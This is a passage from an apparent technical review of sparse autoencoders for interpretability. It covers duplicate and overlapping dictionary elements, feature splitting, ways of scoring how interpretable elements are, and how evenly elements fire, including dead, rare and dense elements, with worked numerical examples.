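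μ ≥ √((m − n) / (n(m − 1)))

Here it is about 0.0146, so even a perfectly arranged dictionary of this size could guarantee uniqueness for at most 34 elements. If the directions were random, the largest similarity among the 537 million pairs would be around 0.095, which could guarantee uniqueness for only five.

Failing the condition does not make an explanation ambiguous. The proof allows for the worst case, in which every overlap is as large as the largest one and they all line up to cancel the same element. Tropp, in *Greed is Good*, introduced a less pessimistic measure called cumulative coherence. It is the largest total overlap between one element and r others:

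μ₁(r) = max over i of the sum of the r largest |dᵢ · dⱼ|, with j ≠ i

In the three-element dictionary, μ₁(1) = 0.8 and μ₁(2) = 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. Standard search methods are certain to find the sparsest explanation with k elements if μ₁(k − 1) + μ₁(k) is below 1. If every element in a dictionary overlaps one other by 0.3 and the rest by at most 0.01, coherence is 0.3 and guarantees success only for explanations with up to two elements, while cumulative coherence guarantees it for up to 21. Both conditions assume exact reconstruction.

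### Counting duplicates

A more practical question is how much of a dictionary is repetition. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, count duplicates as follows:

1. Leave out elements that fire on fewer than one input in a million.
2. Group the rest into clusters in which every pair has a cosine similarity above a threshold.
3. Count all the elements in clusters with more than one member.
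4. Repeat this at thresholds of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and average the four counts.

There is no natural cut-off at which two elements become copies, so a count at one threshold can be misleading. Suppose three elements lie in a plane at 0°, 25° and 50°. Neighbours have a similarity of 0.91, and the outer two have a similarity of 0.64. All three count as duplicates at a threshold of 0.6, but only two do at each of the three higher thresholds, so the average is 2.25. Every pair in a cluster must pass the threshold. Without this rule, a row of elements, each 25° from the next, would form a single cluster even if the elements at its two ends had nothing in common.

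The method can reveal a lot of repetition. In one 12,288-element dictionary for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the average count was 5,564, or 45% of the dictionary. Keeping one element from each cluster at the 0.6 threshold would have removed 41% of the elements, and higher thresholds would have removed fewer.

### Overlap between firing patterns

Co-firing overlap compares the inputs on which two elements fire. The usual version, the Jaccard index, is

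inputs on which both fire / inputs on which at least one fires.

If two elements each fire on 100 inputs and share 50 of them, their overlap is 50/150 = 0.33. The overlap is 1 if they always fire together and 0 if they never do.

The Jaccard index can be low even when one element's inputs are all contained in another's. If "dog" fires on 100 inputs and "labrador" on 10 of those, the index is only 0.1. Dividing the number of shared inputs by the number of inputs for the rarer element instead gives 1, which shows that "labrador" never fires without "dog".

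Overlap also depends on what counts as one input. Choi and colleagues examined five elements related to beer in a CLIP dictionary and found overlaps of 0.36–0.57. They counted whole images, so two elements overlapped even if one fired on a bottle's neck and the other on bubbles elsewhere in the picture. For seven elements related to baseball in the language model Pythia-160M, they counted individual tokens and found overlaps of 0.06–0.28. Because the units differ, the lower overlaps don't mean that the baseball elements are more distinct.

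### What an element means to a reader

Large dictionaries have too many elements for people to label by hand, so a language model usually reads the inputs on which each one fires and writes a short label, such as "units of measurement". Researchers then score the label by how well it predicts when the element fires. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) describes several ways of doing this. In simulation, a language model uses the label to predict how strongly the element fires on each token. In detection, it predicts only whether the element fires anywhere in a text. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the element fires on a highlighted token.

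A low score may mean that the element lacks a clear meaning or that the label describes it badly, perhaps because the labelling model was given too few examples or only the strongest ones. The element might also follow a pattern that people recognise but can't easily put into words. High scores need careful interpretation too, since even networks with random weights can yield elements with convincing labels.

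#### A test without labels

Paulo and Belrose test an element without using a label, by asking whether a judge can tell its inputs from others. The judge sees five excerpts of 32 tokens, four that activate the element and one, the intruder, that does not. Highlighting marks the tokens on which the element fires and, in the intruder, a similar number of random tokens. The four activating excerpts come from the same tenth of the element's range of activations, so the test can assess weak activations as well as strong ones. A judge who guessed at random would pick the intruder 20% of the time.

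They took the test themselves for 105 elements from SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time, and 78% of the time when the excerpts came from the strongest tenth. A third of the elements scored over 80%, and about one in seven scored under 30%. The scores for individual elements are rough, because people saw only 10 to 20 sets of excerpts for each. With 15 sets, an accuracy of 64% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

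Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older language model, ranked the elements much as the people did, with a correlation of 0.83. Fuzzing scores also agreed fairly well with the human results (0.77), but detection scores agreed less (0.48). Another version of the test needs less compute. It uses a small model to turn each excerpt into a vector, then checks whether activating excerpts lie closer to one another than to the rest. Its correlation with the human scores rose from 0.42 to 0.78 after the researchers trained the small model for the task.

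In another variant, all five excerpts activated the element, but one at a different strength. If an element were either on or off and had a single meaning, the odd one out would be impossible to find. When four excerpts came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time. When four came from the weakest tenth and one from the strongest, its accuracy fell to about 13%, below chance. Many elements therefore do not have one meaning that holds equally at every strength. The asymmetry also suggests that strength does not just reflect how much of a single property, such as formality, a text has.

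#### Comparing the meanings of two elements

All these scores assess one element at a time, so they are little help in judging whether elements differ from one another. If a dictionary contained a thousand copies of a good "Canada" element, every copy would score highly. The intruder would always be a text on which none of the copies fired, and would be easy to find.

Comparing labels tests more directly whether elements stand for different things, but the result depends on how specific the labels are. The seven baseball elements could all receive the label "baseball", although they respond to different things, including team names, pitching and field positions. A language model might also describe two copies of the same element in different words.

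A stricter check is to swap two elements' labels. If the first element's label predicts where the second fires as well as the second's own label does, the labels give no reason to treat the elements as different. The result also depends on which texts are used as examples where an element does not fire. Almost any label about baseball can separate baseball from random text, so a baseball element is better tested on texts that activate other baseball elements but not this one.

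### Similar directions can have different meanings

The five beer elements overlap heavily, with pairwise similarities of about 0.5, compared with a typical 0.04 for random directions in CLIP's 768 dimensions. But their strongest examples show different things, such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses.

Overlapping elements cause trouble for an encoder that chooses all the elements at once. Suppose x = (3, 1). Measuring it along d₁, d₂ and d₃ gives 3, 2.6 and 1. An encoder that kept the two largest measurements would choose d₁ and d₂, but d₂ scores well mainly because it resembles d₁. Matching pursuit, a search method from signal processing, chooses one element at a time:

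1. It picks d₁, which has the largest measurement, and gives it a coefficient of 3.
2. It subtracts 3·d₁ from x, which leaves (0, 1).
3. It measures the remainder, which gives 0, 0.8 and 1, and picks d₃ with a coefficient of 1.

The result, 3·d₁ + d₃, is exact. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) proves that the remainder after each step is perpendicular to the element just chosen. A near-copy of that element therefore overlaps little with the remainder, so the search tends to choose a dissimilar element next.

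Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, built this search into an SAE and trained it on images of handwritten digits. Measured by cumulative coherence, the elements of its dictionary overlapped more than those of four ordinary types of SAE, but the elements it chose for any one image overlapped less. In the ordinary SAEs, the two measures went together, with ReLU SAEs highest on both and TopK SAEs lowest on both.

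The elements seemed to have different roles. Those with the largest average coefficients looked like whole digits, and the search usually chose them first. The most frequently used elements looked like pen strokes, which added detail in later steps. A digit and one of its strokes share many pixels, so they must overlap somewhat, even though a reader would describe them differently. The coherence of the whole dictionary is therefore a poor guide to how redundant each explanation is for this kind of SAE.

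The digit experiment was small and used pixels instead of a network's activations. The larger comparison by Choi and colleagues covered two image models and two language models. On average, 24% of the elements in its matching-pursuit SAEs were dead or duplicated, so some of the overlap in such dictionaries is repetition.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* gives a reason why a good dictionary might have overlapping elements. Earlier research on language models suggests that a general concept and its more specific versions tend to have perpendicular directions, while concepts at the same level can overlap. If so, the directions for "cat" and "dog" could overlap because the network represents them as related, and a dictionary with no overlap would misrepresent that relationship.

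Coherence can also be high when two elements are opposites, because it ignores the sign of their similarity. The elements (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have the maximum coherence of 1, although one might stand for formal language and the other for casual language. SAEs whose coefficients can't be negative often need such pairs. The duplicate count uses signed similarity, so it doesn't count them as duplicates.

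### Different directions can share a meaning

#### Feature splitting

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, several more specific elements often replace a single one, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found that an element for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into elements for digits, for letters and for encoded ASCII text.

Choi and colleagues saw the same thing with images, using their own method, which replaces the SAE's encoder with a separate search for each input. An element for golden retrievers in a small CLIP dictionary corresponded to six elements in a dictionary four times as large. Those six responded to features such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. Counting only elements that recurred across training runs, 45–55% of those in the small dictionaries had at least two counterparts in the large ones with this method,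 compared with 12–37% for ReLU SAEs.

The six retriever elements had pairwise similarities of about 0.5, so none would count as a duplicate at a threshold of 0.6 or above. They could still share one meaning for a reader who wants to know how the network represents golden retrievers, and who would need all six. A reader studying how the network detects a muzzle would want them kept separate.

#### Dictionaries of dictionary elements

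Leask and colleagues (2025) looked for shared meaning inside the elements by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the directions in an existing dictionary instead of on activations. The meta-SAE rebuilds each element from a few more basic directions. For example, it breaks down an element for Einstein into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

A duplicate count can miss this kind of sharing. If the three parts are perpendicular and equally strong, the Einstein element has a similarity of 1/√3 = 0.58 to each, just below the lowest threshold. Elements for two different German scientists could share two of their three parts. Their similarity would then be 0.67, so they would count as duplicates at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.7.

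A meta-SAE can't show which description is right. The network may use "Einstein" as a single unit, even if its direction is close to a sum of other directions. The meta-SAE is also a learned dictionary, so its results depend on its own size and sparsity.

#### Concepts that form curves

Some concepts may not correspond to single directions. According to *From Flat to Hierarchical*, researchers have found representations with several dimensions for concepts such as the days of the week. Suppose a network stores the time of day as a position on a circle in a two-dimensional plane. A dictionary can represent this with 36 elements spaced 10° apart, using one at a time and leaving at most 0.8% of the squared length unexplained. It can also use four elements, pointing up, down, left and right, and rebuild any position exactly with at most two of them.

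Neighbours in the 36-element dictionary have a similarity of 0.985, so all 36 elements count as duplicates even at a threshold of 0.9. But removing the duplicates would lose most of the information about the time. The four-element dictionary has no duplicates, yet none of its elements has a natural label, since a time such as 4:30 would be a mixture of two. In both dictionaries, the elements have meaning only as a group.

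#### Fragmented visual concepts

In image models, several elements often split one visible object between them. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, studied this in DINOv2, which computes an activation for each small patch of an image. An element that seemed to detect grass or a staircase would not fire on some patches inside the region, and other elements would fire on those patches instead.

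They trace the problem partly to the training loss, which scores each patch separately. Shuffling the patches of an image would not change the loss, so it does not favour an element that covers a whole region over several that cover scattered pieces. Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, divides the dictionary into two parts. One estimates what a patch shares with its neighbours, and the other accounts for the rest. A penalty pushes neighbouring patches to be similar in the first part and different in the second.

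To measure fragmentation, they found the element that best detected each labelled class of object or surface, and divided its F1 score by that of a linear probe trained on the labels. For TopK SAEs, this ratio averaged 57.5%, so the activations contained information about the classes that no single element captured. The spatial method raised the average to 65.4%, and also improved scores for the other three types of SAE they tested. However, its dictionaries reconstructed activations less well, especially where neighbouring patches differed sharply.

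On artificial images with known concepts, the spatial version of TopK recovered the concepts better than the ordinary version in every comparison. The results for real images are harder to interpret, because a human label such as "grass" may not be the concept that the network uses, and two fragments might represent a real difference, such as that between the edge and the middle of a lawn. The spatial method also favours smooth regions by design, so smoother maps alone are weak evidence that it has found the right concepts.

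#### Elements that never fire together

Two elements can share a meaning even if they never fire on the same input. Models such as CLIP place images and captions in a common space, so one element could represent rabbits in both. But *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) explains that ordinary SAEs for these models often learn elements that fire only on images or only on text.

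They tested a remedy on artificial data, adding a small penalty that encouraged an image and its caption to use the same elements. When shared concepts had the same direction in both media, the penalty raised the accuracy of the match between learned and true elements from 0.29 to 0.52. When the directions differed, accuracy was about 0.82 with or without the penalty, so the penalty did not seem to create false shared concepts. In real models, many elements limited to one medium appeared to carry information about that medium, so an image-only element is not always half of a split concept.

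### When one element per concept is the best code

Even a perfectly trained dictionary can have splitting and absorption. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet when training minimises squared error plus an L1 penalty and the coefficients can't be negative. The theory assumes the best possible coefficients for each input, so it doesn't account for the limits of a real encoder.

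For two elements, the condition can be checked in three steps:

1. Divide the second element's coefficient by its average over all inputs, and subtract 1.
2. Find the range of this number over the inputs on which the first element is off.
3. Check that minus the cosine similarity of the two elements lies within that range.

The same must hold when the two elements are swapped. Suppose the second element fires on 20% of inputs at strength 1, independently of the first. Its average is 0.2, so the number is −1 when it is off and 4 when it is on. The negative of a cosine is always between −1 and 1, so the condition holds for any angle between the elements.

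Suppose "labrador" fires on 10% of inputs, and only when "dog" also fires. On inputs where "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so the number is always −1. The condition then requires a cosine of 1, which would make the two elements identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't have both a "dog" element that fires on every dog and a separate "labrador" element.

The dictionary can have elements for "labrador" and "other dogs", because the two never fire together and each can vary while the other is off. Feature splitting replaces the general concept with a set of such categories. Absorption does the same thing less visibly, because the element that seems to mean "dog" actually means "dogs without an element of their own". Leaving "labrador" out of the dictionary doesn't solve the problem either, because the "dog" element then has to take on part of the "labrador" direction, as in hedging.

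Dorrell's results suggest that one element per concept can be the best code when each concept can be absent while the others keep their full range, or when the concepts exclude one another, like "mammal" and "fish". Concepts that form a hierarchy meet neither condition. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary that meets them could still be wrong.

Dorrell checked an SAE for GPT-2 small on text like its training data and found no violations among 14 million pairs of elements, but violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, an element that responded to occasional French loan words in English text fired very widely on French text, including every time an element for "as" or "like" fired. So two elements that seem distinct on one kind of text, because they rarely fire together, may overlap on another.

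The same theory predicts that elements keep splitting until the dictionary is extremely large. As in absorption, replacing two elements with a single one aligned with the input lowers the L1 penalty. With enough elements, the best dictionary has one for every distinct direction in the data, measured from the offset. If λ is the weight on the L1 penalty, adding another element stops helping only when no activation has an error longer than λ/2. The number of distinct meanings in a dictionary therefore depends partly on its size and the penalty, and can't be taken as the number of concepts in the network.

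### Does penalising similarity help?

One way to reduce repetition is to penalise similar elements during training, as OrtSAE does. Choi and colleagues use a narrower penalty. It compares each element that fires on an input with the most similar other element that fires on the same input, and applies only if their similarity exceeds a set margin. In the CLIP dictionary, this reduced the average duplicate count from 5,564 to 1. In a Pythia-160M dictionary of the same size, the count fell from 3,191 to 0, while explained variance stayed at about 92–93%.

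These figures show that the penalty reduces similarity between elements, but the experiment did not compare the elements' meanings with and without it. The beer and retriever elements came from dictionaries trained with the penalty, and their labels suggest different meanings. However, because the penalty had pushed them apart during training, their moderate similarity is not independent evidence that the network separates these concepts. In sparse probing, the complete method did about as well as the best ordinary SAEs, with no consistent gain.

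A similarity penalty can correct a mistake in the dictionary. In the absorption example, the SAE replaced d₃ with d₂. The SAE's two elements have a similarity of 0.6, compared with 0 for the correct pair, so the penalty favours the correct dictionary.

But suppose the network really uses d₁ and d₂, for two related concepts that never occur together. A strong penalty would again favour d₁ and d₃. An input containing only the second concept, at strength 5, would then need 3·d₁ + 4·d₃, so the element for the first concept would fire even though the first concept was absent. The similarity score would be perfect in both cases, but in this one the penalty would make the dictionary worse.

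A penalty can also lower the score without separating meanings. Suppose two copies of an element each gain a different irrelevant direction, so that each is 0.8 of the original plus 0.6 of something else. Their similarity falls from 1 to 0.64, which passes three of the four thresholds, but they can still fire on the same inputs and deserve the same label. Reconstruction error discourages this but may not prevent it. If the penalty applies only to elements that fire together, it can also fall because two copies divide a concept's inputs between them.

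Using firing patterns as well as directions, as Jin and colleagues did to reduce absorption, may work better. To test whether a penalty makes meanings more distinct, researchers could train dictionaries of the same size and L0 with and without it, then swap labels between each element and its nearest neighbours. If the penalty had separated real concepts, the swapped labels would predict firing less well in the dictionary trained with it than in the one trained without it.

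## Balanced use: how often each element fires

Elements can all have different meanings while a few of them do nearly all the work. To detect this, researchers measure each element's firing frequency:

fⱼ = inputs on which cⱼ is not zero / all inputs

The frequencies of all the elements add up to L0, so their average is L0 divided by the size of the dictionary. With 32,768 elements and an L0 of 50, the average element fires on 0.15% of tokens, or about one in 655. The "Canada" element fires less often, on 0.045% of tokens.

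Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025 that L0 fixes how often elements fire on average, but not how much that frequency varies between elements. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 elements and an L0 of 10. Each element could fire on 1% of inputs, or nine could fire on every input while just one of the other 991 fires on each. L0 penalties and TopK training treat these two dictionaries alike.

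### Reading the histogram

A histogram of firing frequencies shows their spread, but it needs a logarithmic scale because they run from less than one in a million to nearly one. On a linear scale, the "Canada" element and an element a hundred times rarer would both fall in the first bar. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, "Canada" lies at −3.3, an element that fires once per million tokens at −6, and one that fires on half of all tokens at −0.3. Zero has no logarithm, so elements that never fire need a separate bar.

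| Part of the histogram | Rough boundary | What it may contain |
|---|---|---|
| Dead elements | No firings in the sample | Unused elements, or concepts too rare for the sample |
| Very rare cluster | Below 1 in 10,000, if there is a separate peak | Failed elements, or rare concepts |
| Main body | 0.01% to 10% | Most of the elements that researchers can label |
| Dense elements | Above 10% | Properties that every input has, or mixtures of concepts |

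The boundaries are conventions. A gap between two peaks is better evidence than a cut-off that the elements on either side differ in kind.

### The effective number of elements

Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert (2026), in *Binary Sparse Codes*, summarise the spread in one number. Each element's share of all the firings is

qⱼ = fⱼ / (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ),

and the normalised entropy of use is

H = −Σ qⱼ log qⱼ / log m.

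H is 1 when all m elements fire equally often and 0 when only one ever fires. The effective number of elements is mᴴ, the exponential of the entropy before it is divided by log m.

Suppose a dictionary has four elements, and on some sample they fire 97, 1, 1 and 1 times. With natural logarithms, the first contributes 0.97 × 0.030 to the entropy and each of the others contributes 0.01 × 4.605, for a total of 0.168. Dividing by log 4 = 1.386 gives H = 0.12, and the effective number is e^0.168 = 1.18. None of the four is dead, but their use is barely more varied than if the dictionary had only one element. If each fired 25 times, H would be 1 and the effective number would be 4.

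The entropy for dominance measures how evenly a single input is divided among the elements, whereas the entropy for balanced use measures how evenly the firings across a whole sample are divided among them. K-means, for example, always has perfect dominance but may still use all its centres equally often.

In a large dictionary, H can be high even when many elements rarely or never fire. With 32,768 elements, an H of 0.9 means an effective number of about 11,600, or 35% of the dictionary. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) reports an H of 0.755 for a TopK SAE with 4,096 elements and an L0 of 128, trained on the small language model Pythia-70M. Only 12% of its elements were dead, but its effective number was about 530, and the most active tenth of the elements accounted for 86% of the firings.

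### Frequency and contribution

An element that fires often may contribute little. Suppose one element fires on half of all inputs with a coefficient of 0.1, and another fires on 1% with a coefficient of 10. The average squared coefficient is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 for the first and 0.01 × 100 = 1 for the second. The second element fires a fiftieth as often but contributes 200 times as much by this measure. To measure how evenly elements contribute, one can use each element's share of the squared coefficients instead of its share of firings. Overlap between elements complicates these shares, as it does for dominance.

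An element's contribution to the reconstruction also differs from its influence on the network's predictions. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) changed activations in language models by random amounts in random directions. The size of a change correlated only weakly with its effect on the loss, and changes of the same size could have up to a thousand times more effect in some directions than in others. A rare element with small coefficients may therefore still matter to the network's predictions.

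### What the right distribution looks like

The argument for balance is that unused elements waste capacity. If 70% of a 32,000-element dictionary is dead, it can represent at most 9,600 concepts, and each remaining element may have to combine several concepts. In the extreme case, called collapse, only a few elements are ever active. Chaudhry and colleagues found both collapse and repetition in their TopK SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, where 80–88% of the 131,072 elements were dead and the most similar pair had a cosine similarity of 1.000.

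A dictionary's elements should not all fire equally often, because some concepts are more common than others. Chaudhry and colleagues note that language follows a long-tailed, roughly Zipfian distribution, in which an item's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. Grammatical patterns occur constantly, while a particular name or fact may come up once in several million tokens.

Suppose 32,768 concepts follow Zipf's law exactly, an average of 10 are present in each input, and a perfect dictionary gives each concept its own element. The most common element then fires on 91% of inputs and the rarest on one in 36,000. Nine elements are dense. The normalised entropy is only 0.70, and the effective number of elements is about 1,500, less than 5% of the dictionary. A training method that raised the normalised entropy to 1 would have to split common concepts or merge rare ones.

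Even use does not guarantee an informative code. Ramos and colleagues compared ways of encoding images of handwritten digits with 16 active units out of 1,024. Choosing the 16 at random, without looking at the image, used the units most evenly but preserved no information about the digits. Among the learned codes, the effect of evenness depended on the test. One type of autoencoder separated the digits better when it used its units less evenly, but with most methods, an image's nearest neighbours were more likely to show the same digit when use was more even.

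The distribution also depends on the text. An element for a rare disease may never fire on a sample of novels but fire often on medical records. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) argues that training on broad data makes an SAE use its limited number of elements for frequent, generic patterns. SAEs trained only on medical text had elements more specific to medicine and explained up to 20% more variance. Histograms are therefore comparable only if they come from the same kind of text.

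Low entropy alone is not enough to tell whether a dictionary has collapsed or correctly reflects that some concepts are rare. The extremes of the histogram are easier to investigate.

### Dead elements

#### How the count depends on the sample

An element that fires with probability p on each of n independent inputs is silent on all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). For an element that fires once per million tokens, this gives:

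| Tokens in the sample | Chance that the element seems dead |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90% |
| 1 million | 37% |
| 3 million | 5% |
| 10 million | 0.005% |

Rare elements are even easier to miss because real tokens are not independent. A document that mentions a concept once tends to mention it again, so the firings of that concept's element can cluster. If an element fires on one token in a million on average, but in groups of ten, about 90% of million-token samples will contain none of its firings.

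Studies also define dead elements differently. Olmo and colleagues counted an element as dead if it was silent for five consecutive training batches. By this standard, 98% of a TopK SAE's elements were dead at an L0 of 3, but only 26% at an L0 of 64. Some of this difference is expected, because at a lower L0 elements fire less often on average, which makes them more likely to be silent for five batches. Chaudhry and colleagues used windows of at least ten million tokens, so it makes little sense to compare dead rates from the two studies.

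Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, used 100,000 held-out examples because the number of elements that never fired stopped falling at about that point. This suggests that few of their elements fired only slightly less often than once per 100,000 examples, but some could still fire once in ten million.

#### Death from activation outliers

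Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with identical settings on many networks. Almost no elements were dead for GPT-2, but 72% were for AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins. Within ESM3, a protein model, the share of dead elements ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones. Because the settings were identical, these differences had to come from the activations.

In the layers with many dead elements, a few dimensions have large values that barely change from input to input. These outliers differ from massive activations, which appear on only a few tokens. Before training, the SAE's offsets are zero, so an element fires only if the measurement w·x is positive, where w is its row of the encoder matrix W. Writing μ for the mean activation, the measurement has two parts:

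w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

An element's value before the ReLU is the sum of a part that is the same for every input and a part that depends on the input. Suppose one activation dimension is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. An element with a weight of 0.01 on the large dimension gets a constant +10 and fires on every input. An element with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and never fires. ReLU passes no training signal to an element that is off, so training cannot correct the weights of an element that never fires.

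A TopK SAE has more elements that never fire, because even an element with a positive measurement fires only when that measurement is among the k largest. If the constant part dominates, the same k elements fire on every input.

The severity of the problem depends on the ratio

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖,

where σ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. For random encoder weights and n test inputs, Simon and colleagues derive

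share dead through ReLU ≈ Φ(−C/γ)

share dead in a TopK SAE ≈ Φ(t − C/γ).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. C is roughly the largest of n draws of that variable, or 4.26 for 100,000 inputs. t is the cut-off that only a fraction k/m of draws exceed, or 2.42 for k = 64 and m = 8,192 elements. For AlphaFold3, γ is about 15, so the formulas give Φ(−0.28) = 39% and Φ(2.13) = 98%. The measured rate before training was also 98%. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.89 with the two death rates.

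Training revives some of these elements. In tests on artificial data with γ = 20, elements that TopK had excluded because others had larger coefficients recovered within about 200,000 steps, as those larger coefficients shrank. Elements whose measurements were always negative could recover only if the offset b moved towards μ, which it did slowly. When γ was 30 or more, 75–90% of the elements were still dead after two million steps. A common revival method, AuxK, trains dead elements to reconstruct what the live ones miss. It mainly stopped more elements from dying and did not make b move faster.

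The remedy is to set b to the mean activation, or a similar central value, before training, which removes the constant part. In a middle layer of ESM3, about 75% of elements were dead after ordinary training and about 25% with AuxK, but almost none with this starting value of b. The method failed for one model, Evo1, which works on DNA. Only 4 of its 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance, so TopK always selects the few elements aligned with them. Rescaling the components to equal variance solved that problem.

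#### The "feature starvation" account

Chaudhry and colleagues blame similarity between elements instead. Take the nearly identical elements (1, 0) and (0.995, 0.1). An activation equal to the first has coefficients of 1 and 0, and one equal to the second has coefficients of 0 and 1. The two activations differ by only 0.1, but their coefficients differ by 14 times as much. An SAE's encoder is a single layer and would need very large weights to turn such a small difference into such a large one. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that training instead pushes the measurements of these elements below zero, where they stay.

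Their remedy, the adaptive elastic net SAE, gives each element its own L1 penalty and adds a small penalty on squared coefficients. They tested it against a TopK SAE on artificial data in which every true feature contained a shared direction. When the shared direction made the features very similar, 97.7% of the TopK SAE's elements died, compared with 40.9% of the new SAE's. When the features were independent, few elements died in either SAE.

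This experiment does not separate the effect of similarity from that of outliers. Each activation was a sum of 16 features with positive coefficients, so the shared direction was always strongly present and gave the activations a large mean. Based on how the data were generated, γ is about 9 with very similar features and about 0.1 with independent ones. At γ = 9, the formulas of Simon and colleagues predict that about 95% of elements are dead before training in a TopK SAE, and about 30% in an SAE with only a ReLU. The outliers could therefore explain most of the difference between the two SAEs. Repeating the test with the mean subtracted would show how many elements die because of similarity alone.

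The results on language models are mixed too. On Pythia-70M, the new SAE had fewer dead elements than TopK at an L0 of about 32 (1.3% against 13.9%) but more at about 16 (6.6% against 2.3%). On Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the dead share from 88% to 55% at the lower L0 and from 80% to 39% at the highest. The TopK SAEs had no method for reviving dead elements, although most large TopK SAEs use one. All the SAEs started with an offset of zero.

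It is also unclear why the new method spreads use more evenly. Its formula gives the busiest elements the lightest L1 penalty, although Chaudhry and colleagues credit heavier penalties on those elements for the more even use. The penalty on squares is a likelier cause. It favours sharing a concept between similar elements, because two near-copies with coefficients of 1 have squares that add up to 2, while a single element with a coefficient of 2 has a square of 4.

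#### Are the revived elements useful?

Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had a matching element in ESM3 dictionaries. Setting the offset to the centre of the activations raised the count from 61 to 100 for dictionaries with 2,048 elements. An ordinary dictionary four times as large matched only 73. On artificial data, the average similarity between each true feature and its closest element rose from 0.38 to 0.97.

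A lower death rate doesn't always bring this benefit. Normalising each ESM3 activation separately cut the share of dead elements to about 20%, but the resulting dictionary matched fewer concepts than one from ordinary training. In the Llama experiment, at an L0 of about 32, the new SAE had nearly four times as many live elements as the TopK SAE but explained only 20% of the variance, compared with 51% for the TopK SAE. Chaudhry and colleagues did not test whether people could interpret the extra elements. The number of live elements is therefore a poor measure of success unless reconstruction or the recovery of known concepts also improves.

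### Very rare elements

In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), Neel Nanda repeated Bricken and colleagues' experiment on a similar one-layer language model. None of the SAE's 16,384 elements was dead, but the histogram of firing frequencies had two peaks. About 60% of the elements were in the lower-frequency peak, firing on fewer than one token in 10,000. In Bricken and colleagues' dictionary, 4% were dead and 7% were very rare.

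Nearly all the rare elements had almost the same encoder direction (97.5% had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average), so they did not behave like thousands of different rare concepts. On one input, 95% of them, more than 9,000 elements, fired together. But their decoder directions were all different, so checking the dictionary for duplicates would have missed the problem. Removing the whole group lowered the share of loss recovered only from 92% to 91%.

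A second SAE, trained from another seed, had a rare cluster with almost the same encoder direction (similarity 0.96). Nanda took this as a sign that the direction reflected something real in the language model, but could not find out what it meant. When he forced the encoder weights to be perpendicular to it, a new rare cluster formed around a different direction.

A commenter suggested that these elements were still dying. The L1 penalty pushes a useless element to fire as rarely as possible, which happens when its encoder direction puts nearly all activations below the threshold. Many useless elements, including those from another training run, would then converge on the same encoder direction, but nothing would push their decoder directions together. They would also die slowly, because an element's weights change only when it fires.

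This explains the shared encoder direction well but fits the course of training less well. The commenter expected the elements to become steadily rarer, but late in Nanda's run, after about 1.6 billion tokens, their firing rate rose from below one in 100,000 to between one in 30,000 and one in 10,000. His code also periodically reset the rarest elements and did not keep the decoder directions at length 1, so this run can't settle the question.

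Low frequency alone is not a reason to discard an element, because an SAE that correctly learns a rare name will have an element that rarely fires. Comparing the encoder directions of rare elements and checking whether they fire together can distinguish a cluster like Nanda's from a collection of rare concepts. Testing whether SAEs find rare true features is a separate problem that requires data with known features.

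### Dense elements

Dense elements are few, but each appears in many explanations. If a hundred elements each fire on at least 10% of tokens, the average token's explanation includes at least ten of them. Smith and colleagues found that in JumpReLU SAEs, elements that fired more often tended to be harder to interpret, whatever the SAE's L0.

An ordinary average of interpretability scores hides the effect of a few unclear elements that fire often. Suppose 990 elements fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, while ten fire on half of all tokens and score 0.1. The average score is 0.89, but about six elements fire on a typical token, and five of them are low-scoring. Weighting each score by firing frequency, as Smith and colleagues recommend, lowers the average to 0.23.

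#### Removing them with a penalty

Because L0 ignores the spread of frequencies, training will accept a dense element whenever it reduces the error. Smith and colleagues therefore added a penalty on squared frequency, so that the total penalty is proportional to

Σ (fⱼ + fⱼ²/f₀).

For elements that fire much less often than f₀, this penalty is almost the same as penalising L0. It penalises elements that fire much more often than f₀ far more heavily. The penalty largely eliminated dense elements from SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, but reconstruction error was slightly higher at the same L0. Frequency-weighted interpretability stayed the same or improved.

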